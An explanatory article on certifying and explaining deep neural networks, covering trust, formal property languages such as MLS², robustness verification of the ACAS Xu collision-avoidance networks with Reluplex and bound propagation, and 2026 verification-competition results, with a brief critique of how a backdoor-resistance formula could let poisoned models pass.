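# Trustworthiness of deep neural networks: certification and explanation

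## What certification and explanation mean for a neural network

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to example data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Hospitals, carmakers and software companies use such networks to read scans, recognise road signs and produce text. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a network needs grounds for doing so, which researchers discuss under the term trustworthiness. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, defined the term with the equation "Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation". On this definition, a user can trust a system if a certification authority has certified it and someone can explain anything it does.

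Huang and colleagues want systems that learn from data to be certified and explained much as products are in established industries, above all aviation and car making. Before a new aircraft or car reaches customers, its manufacturer must show an authority, such as the European Aviation Safety Agency or Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, that it meets a set of high-level requirements. Explanation continues for as long as the product is in use. Users learn from the manual what behaviour to expect, and when something unexpected happens, investigators can look into it and write a formal report.

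Certification in this sense is a process in which a developer shows an authority, before deployment, that a system meets set requirements. A certificate is a documented guarantee, proved or statistical, that a given network has a stated property under stated assumptions. Some technical authors use "certification" to mean producing certificates. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, also pair certification with explainability, but they use the term to mean provable guarantees on a network's individual decisions, and they take the surrounding regulation for granted. A certificate can serve as evidence in the wider process, but somebody still has to judge whether the property matters and whether the assumptions hold where the network will be used.

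Aviation software has written requirements, and its developers must also show that they followed a sound process. Huang's lecture slides, *Algorithmic Perspectives on Machine Learning Safety*, cite DO-178C for airborne software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles as standards that grew out of this concern. Unlike aviation software, a network that learned its task from examples often has no written requirements, and Huang doubts that human experts could always write complete ones.

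### A network as a function with learned weights

Mathematically, a network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, typically one score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. Between input and output, the numbers pass through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero.

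Kwiatkowska and Zhang use as their running example a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs:

- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

With the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first hidden layer gives 1 and 1, and the second gives 4 and 1. The outputs are 4 and −9, so the network assigns the first label.

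Developers train a real network rather than choosing its weights by hand. They collect data, often inputs paired with the right answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs fit the data well. The developers then use the finished network on new inputs. Problems can arise at each of these three stages. Huang mentions noise, which may affect all of them, attackers who interfere at different points, and distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build the network and the data it receives in use. The leading networks already had millions of neurons when Huang and colleagues wrote their survey. A person who reads the weights of such a network learns almost nothing about what it will do, which is why people call it a black box.

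### Four kinds of guarantee

Verification means checking whether a network has a property and backing the answer with a guarantee. Kwiatkowska and Zhang express a property as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. The property holds if every input that meets the precondition leads to an output that meets the postcondition. Huang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of guarantee, and the small network can illustrate all of them if each input can range from −1 to 1.

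A Boolean guarantee is a yes-or-no answer about whether a property holds, with a proof if it does and a counterexample if it doesn't. For example, the first label always scores at least as high as the second. ReLU never returns a negative number, so z₃ and z₄ are at least zero, which makes y₁ at least zero and y₂ at most zero. This proves the property for infinitely many inputs at once. However, y₁ does not always stay below 5, because the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 give y₁ = 6.

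The proof about the two labels would be a perfect certificate of stability, because no change to the input can push the second label ahead of the first. But a certificate covers only the stated property, and the same proof shows that the network is useless for telling two things apart.

An approximate guarantee bounds a quantity from one side. Suppose an engineer wants to know how large y₁ can get. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so neither z₁ nor z₂ can exceed 2, and y₁ = z₁ + 3z₂ cannot exceed 8. The bound is correct but loose, because no input makes both z₁ and z₂ equal to 2.

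An anytime guarantee has an upper and a lower bound, and a longer computation brings them closer together. The counterexample above shows that y₁ reaches 6. If the engineer splits the range of x₂ at zero and repeats the calculation for each half, the upper bounds are 7 and 5, so the true maximum lies between 6 and 7. Another round of splitting lowers the upper bound from 7 to 6.5.

All three of these need a mathematical proof. Where a proof is too hard to get, a statistical guarantee attaches a probability to the claim. If 3,000 inputs drawn at random from some source produce no violation, an engineer can state with 95 per cent confidence that at most about one input in a thousand from that source would violate the property. The statement lapses if the inputs start to come from somewhere else. (Later in the same survey Huang and colleagues rename the four kinds deterministic, one-sided, converging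 and statistical.)

The choice among them depends largely on how much computation they need. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call a verification method sound if every property it verifies holds, and complete if it never returns "unknown" and never rejects a property that holds. The first calculation of the bound on y₁ was sound but incomplete, because its upper bound of 8 was too loose to confirm that y₁ stays below 7, although it does. Incomplete methods can handle larger networks than complete ones. Complete methods must solve a problem that is NP-hard even for simple conditions on inputs and outputs, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every large case. Computer proofs can also be wrong, because solvers that calculate with rounded numbers can return incorrect results, as Huang and colleagues point out.

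Testing is faster than verification but does not produce a proof. A tester runs the network on a large but finite set of inputs and checks each output against an oracle, a rule for deciding whether the behaviour was correct. A failed test refutes a property as conclusively as a verifier's counterexample does. A thousand passed tests on the small network would not guarantee correct behaviour on the inputs in between, whereas the short proof above covers them all. Passed tests can still support an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose.

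How much support tests give depends on how well they cover the network's possible behaviour. Testers measure this with coverage metrics, which score from 0 to 1 the share of a set of objectives that the tests have exercised. These metrics come from ordinary software testing, where each input follows one path through the program. In a neural network, each input activates many neurons that jointly determine the output. Huang and colleagues conclude that counting covered neurons does not measure what the network actually does and that the borrowed method needs careful validation, so a high score is currently weak evidence.

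### Two readings of explanation

Huang and colleagues also define explanation. An instance-wise explanation is a second representation of one input, no larger than the original, that helps a person understand the output, such as a photograph with the decisive pixels highlighted. They consider such an explanation valid if human users would score it above 1 − ε on a scale from 0 to 1, for some small number ε. A model explanation is a simpler model that imitates the network and that a person can follow. They also include accounts of how information flows through a network during training.

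That standard would not satisfy an accident investigator, because people may give a high score to a highlighted image that looks sensible but has little to do with the network's computation. The definition omits faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computes.

In the slides, whose latest references date from 2024, Huang repeats the equation and gives each term a purpose. Certification is "for information", which seems to mean establishing facts about a network, one property at a time. Explanation is "for communication", addressed to stakeholders at a suitable level of detail. Huang also makes certification depend on explanation, writing, "For certification, we need not only correct classification but also correct explanation", and illustrates the point with an image classifier, marking outputs that are wrong or that have counter-intuitive explanations.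 The reasoning is presumably that a network that labels photographs "sheep" because of the grass will pass a test on ordinary photographs but fail when a sheep stands on a road.

Certification and explanation therefore overlap. Huang lists explanation among the five activities that make up the certification framework, along with falsification (the search for failures), verification, enhancement and reliability assessment. The earlier survey had suggested a weaker link, that better understanding of a network might help verifiers find properties worth specifying. Explanation thus has two purposes, and an explanation that serves one well may serve the other badly. Evidence for an authority must be faithful and can be highly technical, while an explanation for a patient or a driver must be intelligible, which means leaving out some detail.

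### Trust and warranted reliance

Trustworthiness is also distinct from trust. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, expecting the other to do something important to them, whether or not they can monitor or control the other. Trust in this sense is an attitude. Durán and Pozzi (2025) explain in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* that trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party, and is what makes the attitude warranted.

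Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients very probably trusted her, because they did not know she was unqualified. In the opposite case, listeners withhold trust from people who deserve it, out of prejudice about their sex, race or class. The Alemi case also bears on certification, because a credential that nobody checks can produce trust without the trustworthiness that would justify it.

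Huang and colleagues' survey quotes the 1995 definition of trust by Mayer and colleagues, which fits a neural network poorly. They meant it for a party whom the truster sees as acting with a will of its own, and they denied that predictability is enough for trust. A manager who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but staff do not trust that manager with bad news. Mayer and colleagues also observed that strong outside controls let people cooperate without trust, because little is at risk. Certification resembles such a control, so on their account it would partly replace trust.

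Several philosophers go further and hold that people cannot trust software at all. They commonly treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor, such as the other party's goodwill or commitment. A driver relies on a car to start but would be foolish to feel betrayed when it does not. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) divides trust into confidence, belief in competence, vulnerability, the possibility of betrayal and a belief about motives, and concludes that AI can satisfy only the first three, which amount to reliance. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) reaches the same conclusion for medicine. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on trustworthy AI, called the group's guiding idea "conceptual nonsense".

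Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the argument that AI systems cannot be trustworthy because trustworthiness requires the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations, and AI systems have none of these. The argument depends on that requirement, which the engineering definition does not need. Certificates and explanations provide grounds for relying on a network and do not concern its motives, and Ryan grants that people can rely on AI. If "trustworthiness" in the equation means warranted reliance, the engineering does not need to change.

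Zanotti and colleagues describe existing accounts of roughly this kind, which base an AI system's trustworthiness on its performance and on the justification for people's beliefs about that performance. In one of them, by Ferrario and colleagues, a physician trusts a medical AI once they rely on it without gathering further information about its capabilities. A good certificate could justify the physician's decision to stop checking. Zanotti and colleagues find such accounts too narrow because they don't distinguish trustworthy AI from AI that is merely reliable. They want the word "trustworthy" to also cover ethical choices in design and use.

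Part of the philosophers' objection still applies after the change of wording. Ryan warns that calling software trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who develop and use it. The aviation model partly addresses this because it includes a manufacturer and an authority, who can both make commitments and answer for failures.

The idea of warranted reliance also leaves open how much explanation the warrant requires. Some philosophers hold that people need to see how an algorithm works before they can justifiably believe its outputs. Durán and Pozzi report that defenders of computational reliabilism accept that the algorithm is opaque and look instead to indicators of reliability, such as its technical robustness and its fit with established scientific practice. If they are right, certification could establish most of a network's trustworthiness without explanation.

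### Six properties

Reliance is always reliance on something for a purpose, and a network may deserve it in one respect and not in another. A property, in the sense that matters for certificates, is a condition on a network, its training or its data that someone can state precisely enough to check. Huang lists eight known threats that can give rise to such conditions. Two of them are model stealing and model inversion, in which an attacker copies a model or reconstructs data from it. The other six are these:

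- Generalisation is how well performance on the training data carries over to new inputs.
- Uncertainty concerns how far a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Robustness is the stability of the output under small or specified changes to the input.
- Data poisoning is a change to the training data that makes the trained model misbehave; the property to certify is resistance to it.
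- A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only when an input carries a trigger; the property is its absence.
- Membership inference means working out from a model whether a particular record was in its training data; the property is a limit on how well anyone can do this.

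## A formal language for the properties a certificate should cover

A one-line definition of robustness, such as "stability of the output under small changes to the input", is too vague for an authority to check. Two developers could both promise robustness but mean different changes and different degrees of stability. Computer scientists who prove facts about software avoid this problem by writing each property in a language with exact rules. Bensalem, Huang and colleagues (2024) present such a language for machine learning, called MLS², in *Bridging formal methods and machine learning with model checking and global optimisation*. They use it to express the six properties already defined, as well as model stealing, model inversion, interpretability and fairness.

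### Events, time and probability

An MLS² formula can refer to events in a network's life cycle, mainly training and inference (the use of the trained network on an input). It places conditions on these events with two operators from temporal logic, □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"). For example, □(inference ⇒ A) means that condition A holds whenever someone uses the network, and ¬◇(training ∧ B) means that no training run ever meets condition B.

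The smallest statements in the language, its atoms, concern probability distributions. A classifier's scores form a distribution over the possible labels, written P(Y | x, w) for an input x and weights w. Developers usually start training from random weights and present the examples in random order, so one dataset d can produce many networks, and P(W | d) is the distribution of the weights that may result. Huang adds the distribution from which the data come, and distances between distributions. These distances can be used to measure fairness. If a lender's network approves 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women, the two distributions of answers are 0.1 apart in total variation, a common measure of distance, and a fairness property can set a maximum for that distance.

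### The robustness formula

For a network with weights w and an input x, Huang writes robustness like this:

□ (inference ⇒ ∀r: ‖r‖₂ ≤ c ⇒ |P(Y | x + r, w)(ŷ) − P(Y | x, w)(ŷ)| ≤ ε)

Here r is a change added to the input, and ∀r means "for every r". The length of the change, ‖r‖₂, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and c is the greatest length the property covers. In a 784-pixel image, a limit of 0.28 allows a change of 0.01 to every pixel or a change of 0.28 to a single one. ŷ is the label the network predicts, presumably on the unchanged input. The vertical bars enclose the difference between that label's scores with and without the change, and ε is the largest difference allowed. The formula means that, whenever the network is in use, no change of length c or less moves the score of the predicted label by more than ε.

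The formula does not guarantee that the label stays the same. Suppose a network chooses between two labels, ε is 0.1, and the predicted label has a score of 0.55. A small change to the input may lower that score to 0.45, which raises the other label's score to 0.55. The network then predicts the other label, but the formula still holds. With two labels, an engineer can prevent this by also requiring a starting score above 0.5 + ε. With three labels, even a tolerance of zero does not by itself keep the label the same. Scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 can become 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, and the network then predicts the second label although the first label's score has not changed.

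The formula can also reject a network whose decision stays the same. If an output falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the change exceeds the tolerance of 0.1, but the label does not change. A certificate about decisions therefore needs the more usual definition, which requires the network to give the same answer for x and for every input within a stated distance of x. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) call this local robustness in *The CAISAR Platform*.

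### The backdoor formula

Huang's backdoor formula compares two training sets, the usual data d and the same data with an attacker's additions d′. In slightly shortened notation, it is:

¬◇ (training ∧ Resistant(d) ∧ ¬Resistant(d ∪ d′))

Resistant(d) = ¬∃r ∀x ∀y: E[P(Y | x + r, w)(t)] ≥ E[P(Y | x + r, w)(y)]

Here, t is the label the attacker wants, and E is an average over the weights that training on d may produce. A model is resistant if no single trigger r makes t score at least as high as every other label y on every input x. The whole formula means that, in any training run where the usual data would give a resistant model, the poisoned data would too.

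The words "on every input" make the property much too easy to satisfy. Suppose a pattern makes a road-sign model classify 999,999 of a million photographs of stop signs as speed limits. Because it fails on one photograph, it does not count as a trigger, and the poisoned model passes as resistant. Taken literally, the property is even easier to satisfy. If x ranges over every possible list of numbers, then so does x + r, and only a model that ranks t at the top on every input has a trigger at all.

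A model can also pass for the opposite reason, that training on the usual data already gives it a universal trigger. Resistant(d) is then false, so the condition inside the brackets never holds and the formula is true. This makes sense for deciding whether the attacker's data caused the trigger, but a buyer would want to know about the trigger whatever its cause. Huang defines a second condition for whether a single trained network has a trigger, but there too the trigger must succeed on every input.

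Because MLS² can refer to the distribution of the data, the formula could be repaired by counting any r that succeeds on more than, say, 1 per cent of inputs drawn from that distribution. Someone would have to choose the percentage, and that choice would determine which attacks the certificate covers.

### Checking a formula by global optimisation

Bensalem and colleagues favour checking MLS² properties by global optimisation, which searches a whole region for the best or worst value of a quantity, with a proof that the search converges on the true answer. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Global optimization of objective functions represented by ReLU networks* that ordinary verifiers answer yes-or-no questions. An optimiser instead finds how bad the worst case is.

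One version of the method relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that the output never changes by more than K for each unit of change in the input. Suppose a photograph can darken by an amount t between 0 and 1, K is 1, and an engineer wants to know how low the score of the correct label can fall. The search might go as follows:

1. The engineer runs the network at both ends and gets 0.9 at t = 0 and 0.7 at t = 1. From 0.9 the score can fall no faster than a line of slope −1, and it must get back to 0.7 along a slope of at most 1. The two lines meet at t = 0.6, at a height of 0.3, so the score is never below 0.3.
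2. A run at t = 0.6 gives 0.6. New lines on either side of this point meet at t = 0.45 and t = 0.75, both at a height of 0.45, which becomes the new lower bound.
3. Runs at those two points both give 0.65, and the lower bound rises to 0.55.

After five runs, the engineer has an anytime guarantee that the lowest score lies between 0.55 and 0.6. If there are only two labels, darkening cannot change the answer. Huang's robustness formula with a tolerance of 0.1 would still fail, because the score drops by 0.2 between the two ends.

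The proof holds only if the slope never exceeds K. If the true slope could reach 10, there might be a narrow dip between two of the tested points. Overestimating K keeps the proof valid but loosens the bound. With K = 2, the first lower bound would have been −0.2, which is useless because the score cannot be negative. The number of input dimensions is a greater obstacle, since testing every combination of ten values for each of 784 pixels would take 10⁷⁸⁴ runs. Huang describes a tool called GeoRobust that searches over the settings of a geometric transformation instead of individual pixels, which leaves far fewer dimensions.

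Huang also concedes that verification mostly deals with robustness and handles only deterministic quantities, while machine-learning problems are mostly statistical. MLS² can therefore express properties that current methods cannot prove. For example, the backdoor formula includes an average over all the networks that training might produce. An engineer could estimate that average by training many networks, but this would give a statistical guarantee at best.

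### The language within the five-part framework

Once a property has a formula, the activities in Huang's certification framework can all use it. Falsification looks for a violation. For robustness, one of the earliest attacks searches for the smallest perturbation r that makes the network give the input x + r a chosen wrong label. Verification tries to prove that no violation exists. Enhancement changes the training or the trained network so that it better satisfies the property, for instance by training on attacked inputs. Reliability is the probability that the network operates without failure for a stated period in a stated environment, so an assessor must also weight each failing input by how likely it is to occur.

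Explanation, the remaining activity, fits this scheme less well because it normally produces an account for a person rather than a verdict on a formula. But Bensalem and colleagues include interpretability among their ten properties, which makes at least part of explanation something to certify.

In the keynote lecture *Towards Certification of Deep Learning*, Huang (2022) concluded that no single tool can certify deep learning, that none of the five activities was mature, and that an expressive formal language would "probably" help. The later slides repeat all three judgements and add that the language should come with a model-checking algorithm, which automatically checks whether a system satisfies a temporal formula. MLS² thus looks more like a plan for organising the work than a finished tool.

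### Other specification languages

Huang's robustness formula does not include the correct label, so a network that consistently mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post can satisfy it. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) avoids this problem with a logic of possible worlds, in which each world is a dataset that someone could use to test a classifier. An operator K (unrelated to the Lipschitz constant) means that a statement holds on every dataset whose inputs lie within a set distance of the originals. Robustness is then defined by applying K to recall, the share of real pedestrians that the classifier detects. An altered image counts only if a human would still see a pedestrian in it.

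Kawamoto also uses this construction to define new properties. Replacing recall with precision, the share of detections that are real, gives robustness against false alarms, which matters because a car that brakes for a false alarm may be hit from behind. Kawamoto knew of no earlier formalisation of this property. The logic also covers generalisation error and several kinds of fairness, but not training, time or explainability, so it could not express Huang's backdoor formula. Kawamoto adds that testing the robustness formulas takes impractically long unless the number of possible datasets is small.

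Another approach specifies properties that can be checked without knowing the right answer. A bank may not know whether an applicant deserves a loan, but it can require that an applicant the network refuses would still be refused if their income fell. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, call this a 2-safety property because checking it takes two runs of the network. Their language, NOMOS, can express properties that involve any number of runs. One property of a simulated moon lander takes twenty runs, ten from one starting position and ten from an easier one, with the same random events in each pair. The easier start must not produce fewer successful landings. Robustness and fairness are special cases of these properties. The software tests the properties users write until a set budget runs out, but it does not prove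 that they hold.

CAISAR, a platform by Alberti and colleagues, aims to prove that networks meet their requirements. VNN-LIB, the standard input language for network verifiers, allows only linear conditions on the inputs and outputs of one network. CAISAR lets a user require, for example, that the outputs of two networks never differ by more than 0.125 on any input of five numbers between 0 and 1. It translates the requirement into queries for nine existing verifiers without modifying them.

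Alberti and colleagues also describe an "embedding gap" between the property a person has in mind and the one a tool proves. Software often rescales an image before the network receives it. If it divides every pixel value by 0.25, a proof about changes of up to 0.01 at the network's input covers changes of only up to 0.0025 in the photograph. A certificate should therefore state the rescaling as part of the property. Verifiers also usually treat numbers as exact, while networks compute with rounded ones.

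All these languages describe networks, but a vehicle also has other components. In *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022) use a temporal logic about past events to specify whole systems that include networks, and they apply it to two complex cases. A shorter version, *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems (Extended Abstract)*, acknowledges that the logic lacks a measure of how close a system comes to meeting a requirement. MLS² provides such a measure through its probabilities and distances.

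### Incomplete specifications

However expressive a formal language is, someone has to know what to write in it. Huang doubts that experts can always write complete requirements, because the environment is uncertain and learning changes a system over time. In *Algorithmic Perspectives on the Certification of Machine Learning*, which appears to be an earlier set of slides, Huang drew a milder conclusion from the same two difficulties, that no one method suits every case.

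Perception tasks pose a more basic difficulty than either cause, because developers have no formal definition of what the network should recognise. Seshia, in lecture slides on formal specification, asks how anyone would specify "a car". If engineers could define a car in terms of pixels, they could write an ordinary program to apply the definition and would not need to train a network on labelled examples. *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath) lists this lack of formal requirements among the reasons why networks are hard to analyse. The lack also helps to explain why researchers have concentrated on local robustness, which engineers can state without defining a car.

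Rozier (2016), in *Specification*, calls specification arguably the biggest bottleneck in formal methods and warns of "garbage in, garbage out". An incomplete specification is less harmful than a wrong one because whatever a verifier proves from it is still true, but readers may assume the proof covers every requirement. Developers can leave less unproved by using properties like the bank's rule about income, which constrain a network without defining the right answer. They can also set requirements for the whole system, such as "keep two metres from any obstacle", which refers to positions and not to what an obstacle looks like. For what remains, they have to use labelled test data in place of a specification, and the guarantee becomes statistical.

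Despite Huang's doubt, an authority could therefore still certify a network one property at a time, but it could not expect a list of formulas to cover everything the network must do. For a network that recognises cars, the authority would have to accept a partial list and judge whether it is long enough.

### Adding and dropping properties

A good reason to add a property is that a network could satisfy everything already on the list and still cause harm. Abuse, in which someone uses a working system for a harmful purpose, seems to qualify. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, lists it with data poisoning, evasion and privacy breaches in its work on attacks. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison may be accurate, robust and free of backdoors, and none of the ten properties obviously rules out its answer. A property covering abuse would still have to be precise enough to check,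 which would require deciding which answers are harmful.

Some candidate properties belong in the certification process but not in a formal language about networks. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), written by an industrial working group, lists robustness, explainability, auditability, data quality, maintainability and resilience as necessary but not sufficient. Auditability is the extent to which outsiders can examine how developers built and verified a system. An authority can judge this from records and access, but a formula about weights and scores could not establish it.

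A certificate can omit a property that is implied by another it covers. Kawamoto proves that a classifier which resists every kind of misclassification also resists attacks aimed at one particular wrong label, at the same level of probability, so the narrower property doesn't need its own certificate. A certificate can also omit a property that is irrelevant to how the network is used. For example, a network trained only on simulated flights has no personal records to reveal, so it doesn't need a limit on membership inference. The backdoor property should stay because the danger is real, but its formula needs rewriting because it lets dangerous models pass.

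## Robustness: an aircraft collision-avoidance network and larger image classifiers

Most proofs about neural networks concern robustness, and the best-known early ones are about ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises drones whether to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers began with a table of the best advice for each combination of sensor readings, but the table took up more than two gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft electronics. They then trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Together the networks take up less than three megabytes.

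Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is necessary, and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It chooses among the 45 networks according to its previous advice (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (rounded to one of nine values).

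Developers of collision-avoidance systems had relied on tests, including 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove ten properties of the networks instead. Property 3 requires that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. It applies to every input that satisfies these inequalities, in feet, radians and feet per second:

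- 1,500 ≤ distance ≤ 1,800
- −0.06 ≤ direction of the intruder ≤ 0.06
- relative heading ≥ 3.10 (exactly opposite headings would give π)
- own speed ≥ 980
- intruder's speed ≥ 960

For all these inputs, the score for "clear of conflict" must be greater than the smallest of the other four scores. Katz and colleagues' solver searched for an input that breaks this rule and proved that none exists for any of the 42 networks they checked.

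The proof covers infinitely many encounters, but they all fall within a narrow range. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second. Even a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, would barely change the aircraft's course in that time. The property also allows a turn in either direction, including the wrong one.

| Property | Situation | Required advice | Result in 2017 |
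|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, time ran out on 4 |
| 2 | As in 1 | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst option | Proved for 1 network, failed on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
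| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved for 1 network |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Time ran out on 1 network |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | Failed on 1 network |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advice weak right | Strong left | Proved for 1 network |
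| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network |

The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that simulations had already shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The failure of property 2 showed that the requirement was wrong. Katz and colleagues report that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. An authority would want to know which failures led to a better network and which led the developers to drop a requirement.

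Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five inputs to one of the networks. At three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in the input values altered the advice, but at the other two a change of 0.05 or less did. Proving robustness for every input at once would require two copies of the network side by side, and they managed such proofs only for small networks.

### How Reluplex works

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. The weighted sums in a network are linear, but ReLU is not. A ReLU neuron is active when it passes its value on and inactive when it returns zero. If a solver fixes the state of every neuron, the problem becomes linear. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so no solver can try them all.

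Reluplex avoids most of these combinations by letting neurons break the ReLU rule for a while. Take the small network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between 0 and 1, and suppose an engineer wants to know whether y can reach 0.6. Since x is never negative, ReLU(x) is just x. Write b for x − 0.5, the value that enters the other neuron, and f for the value that leaves it. A run could go like this:

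1. The solver ignores the link between b and f and finds a solution to the linear part: x = 0.6, b = 0.1, f = 0 and y = 0.6.
2. The ReLU rule requires f to be 0.1. The solver corrects f, which lowers y to 0.5, so it raises x to 0.7. Now b is 0.2, and f is wrong again.
3. After five such repairs the solver splits the problem. If the neuron is inactive, x is at most 0.5, and so is y. If it is active, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Neither case reaches 0.6, so no input does.

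The solver could even have avoided the split. Because f is never negative, y can reach 0.6 only if x is at least 0.6. Then b is at least 0.1, so the neuron must be active. Deductions of this kind made Reluplex practical. Katz and colleagues found that, after splitting on about a tenth of the neurons, the solver could often work out the states of the rest. Even so, checking property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which the solver finished.

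### Bounds and branches

Most of today's leading tools work with ranges of values. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates each neuron's lowest and highest values from those of the neurons before it. In the small network, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, which puts y between −0.5 and 1. These bounds are correct but loose. For y to equal 1, x would have to be 1 in the first neuron and at most 0.5 in the second, which is impossible because both receive the same x. Interval arithmetic does not account for this.

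Splitting at x = 0.5 solves the problem. Below that point, the second neuron is inactive and y = x, so y is at most 0.5. Above it, both neurons are active, x cancels out and y is exactly 0.5. Plain intervals don't capture this cancellation, so they would still allow y to reach 1 on the upper half. Tools therefore carry formulas in x through the network, a method called linear bound propagation.

When a tool has not determined a neuron's state, it encloses the ReLU curve between two straight lines. For b between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(b) is at least b and at most (b + 0.5)/2, which equals x/2. Hence y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 and at least x − x/2, which is never negative. These lines give the exact range of y, from 0 to 0.5, without a split. ReLU(b) is also at least 0, but using that lower line instead of b gives a looser upper bound on y, of 1.

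In a larger network, the gaps between the lines and the true curves add up, and the bounds may be too loose to prove the property whichever lines the tool picks. Branch-and-bound then divides the problem in two, either by splitting the range of an input or by fixing a neuron as active in one part and inactive in the other. The tool calculates bounds for each part, discards any part where the bounds prove the property, and divides the rest again. It stops when no parts are left, when it finds a counterexample, or when time runs out.

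### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare these tools every year in the VNN-COMP competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. The results for July 2026 list thirteen tools. The organisers ran every tool on cloud computers of equal cost (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each task consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

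The ACAS Xu networks have become an easy test. Three tools decided all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds per combination. The property held in 139 and failed in 47. The set includes the cases on which Reluplex ran out of time.

The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound and searches for the best slopes of the bounding lines. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the competition. Vibecheck came second. Its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

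| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Tasks decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Vision transformers (CIFAR-10 images) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks (CIFAR-100 images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network (TinyImageNet images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
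| VGG-16 (ImageNet images) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers have fewer than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16 but were much harder. One reason is that some of the VGG-16 tasks change only a single pixel, so most neurons probably stay active or stay inactive for every allowed value of that pixel. Another is that the organisers of the transformer benchmark had removed the images that a simple method could verify.

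SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much branching contributes. It searches for counterexamples and propagates bounds but never branches. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982.

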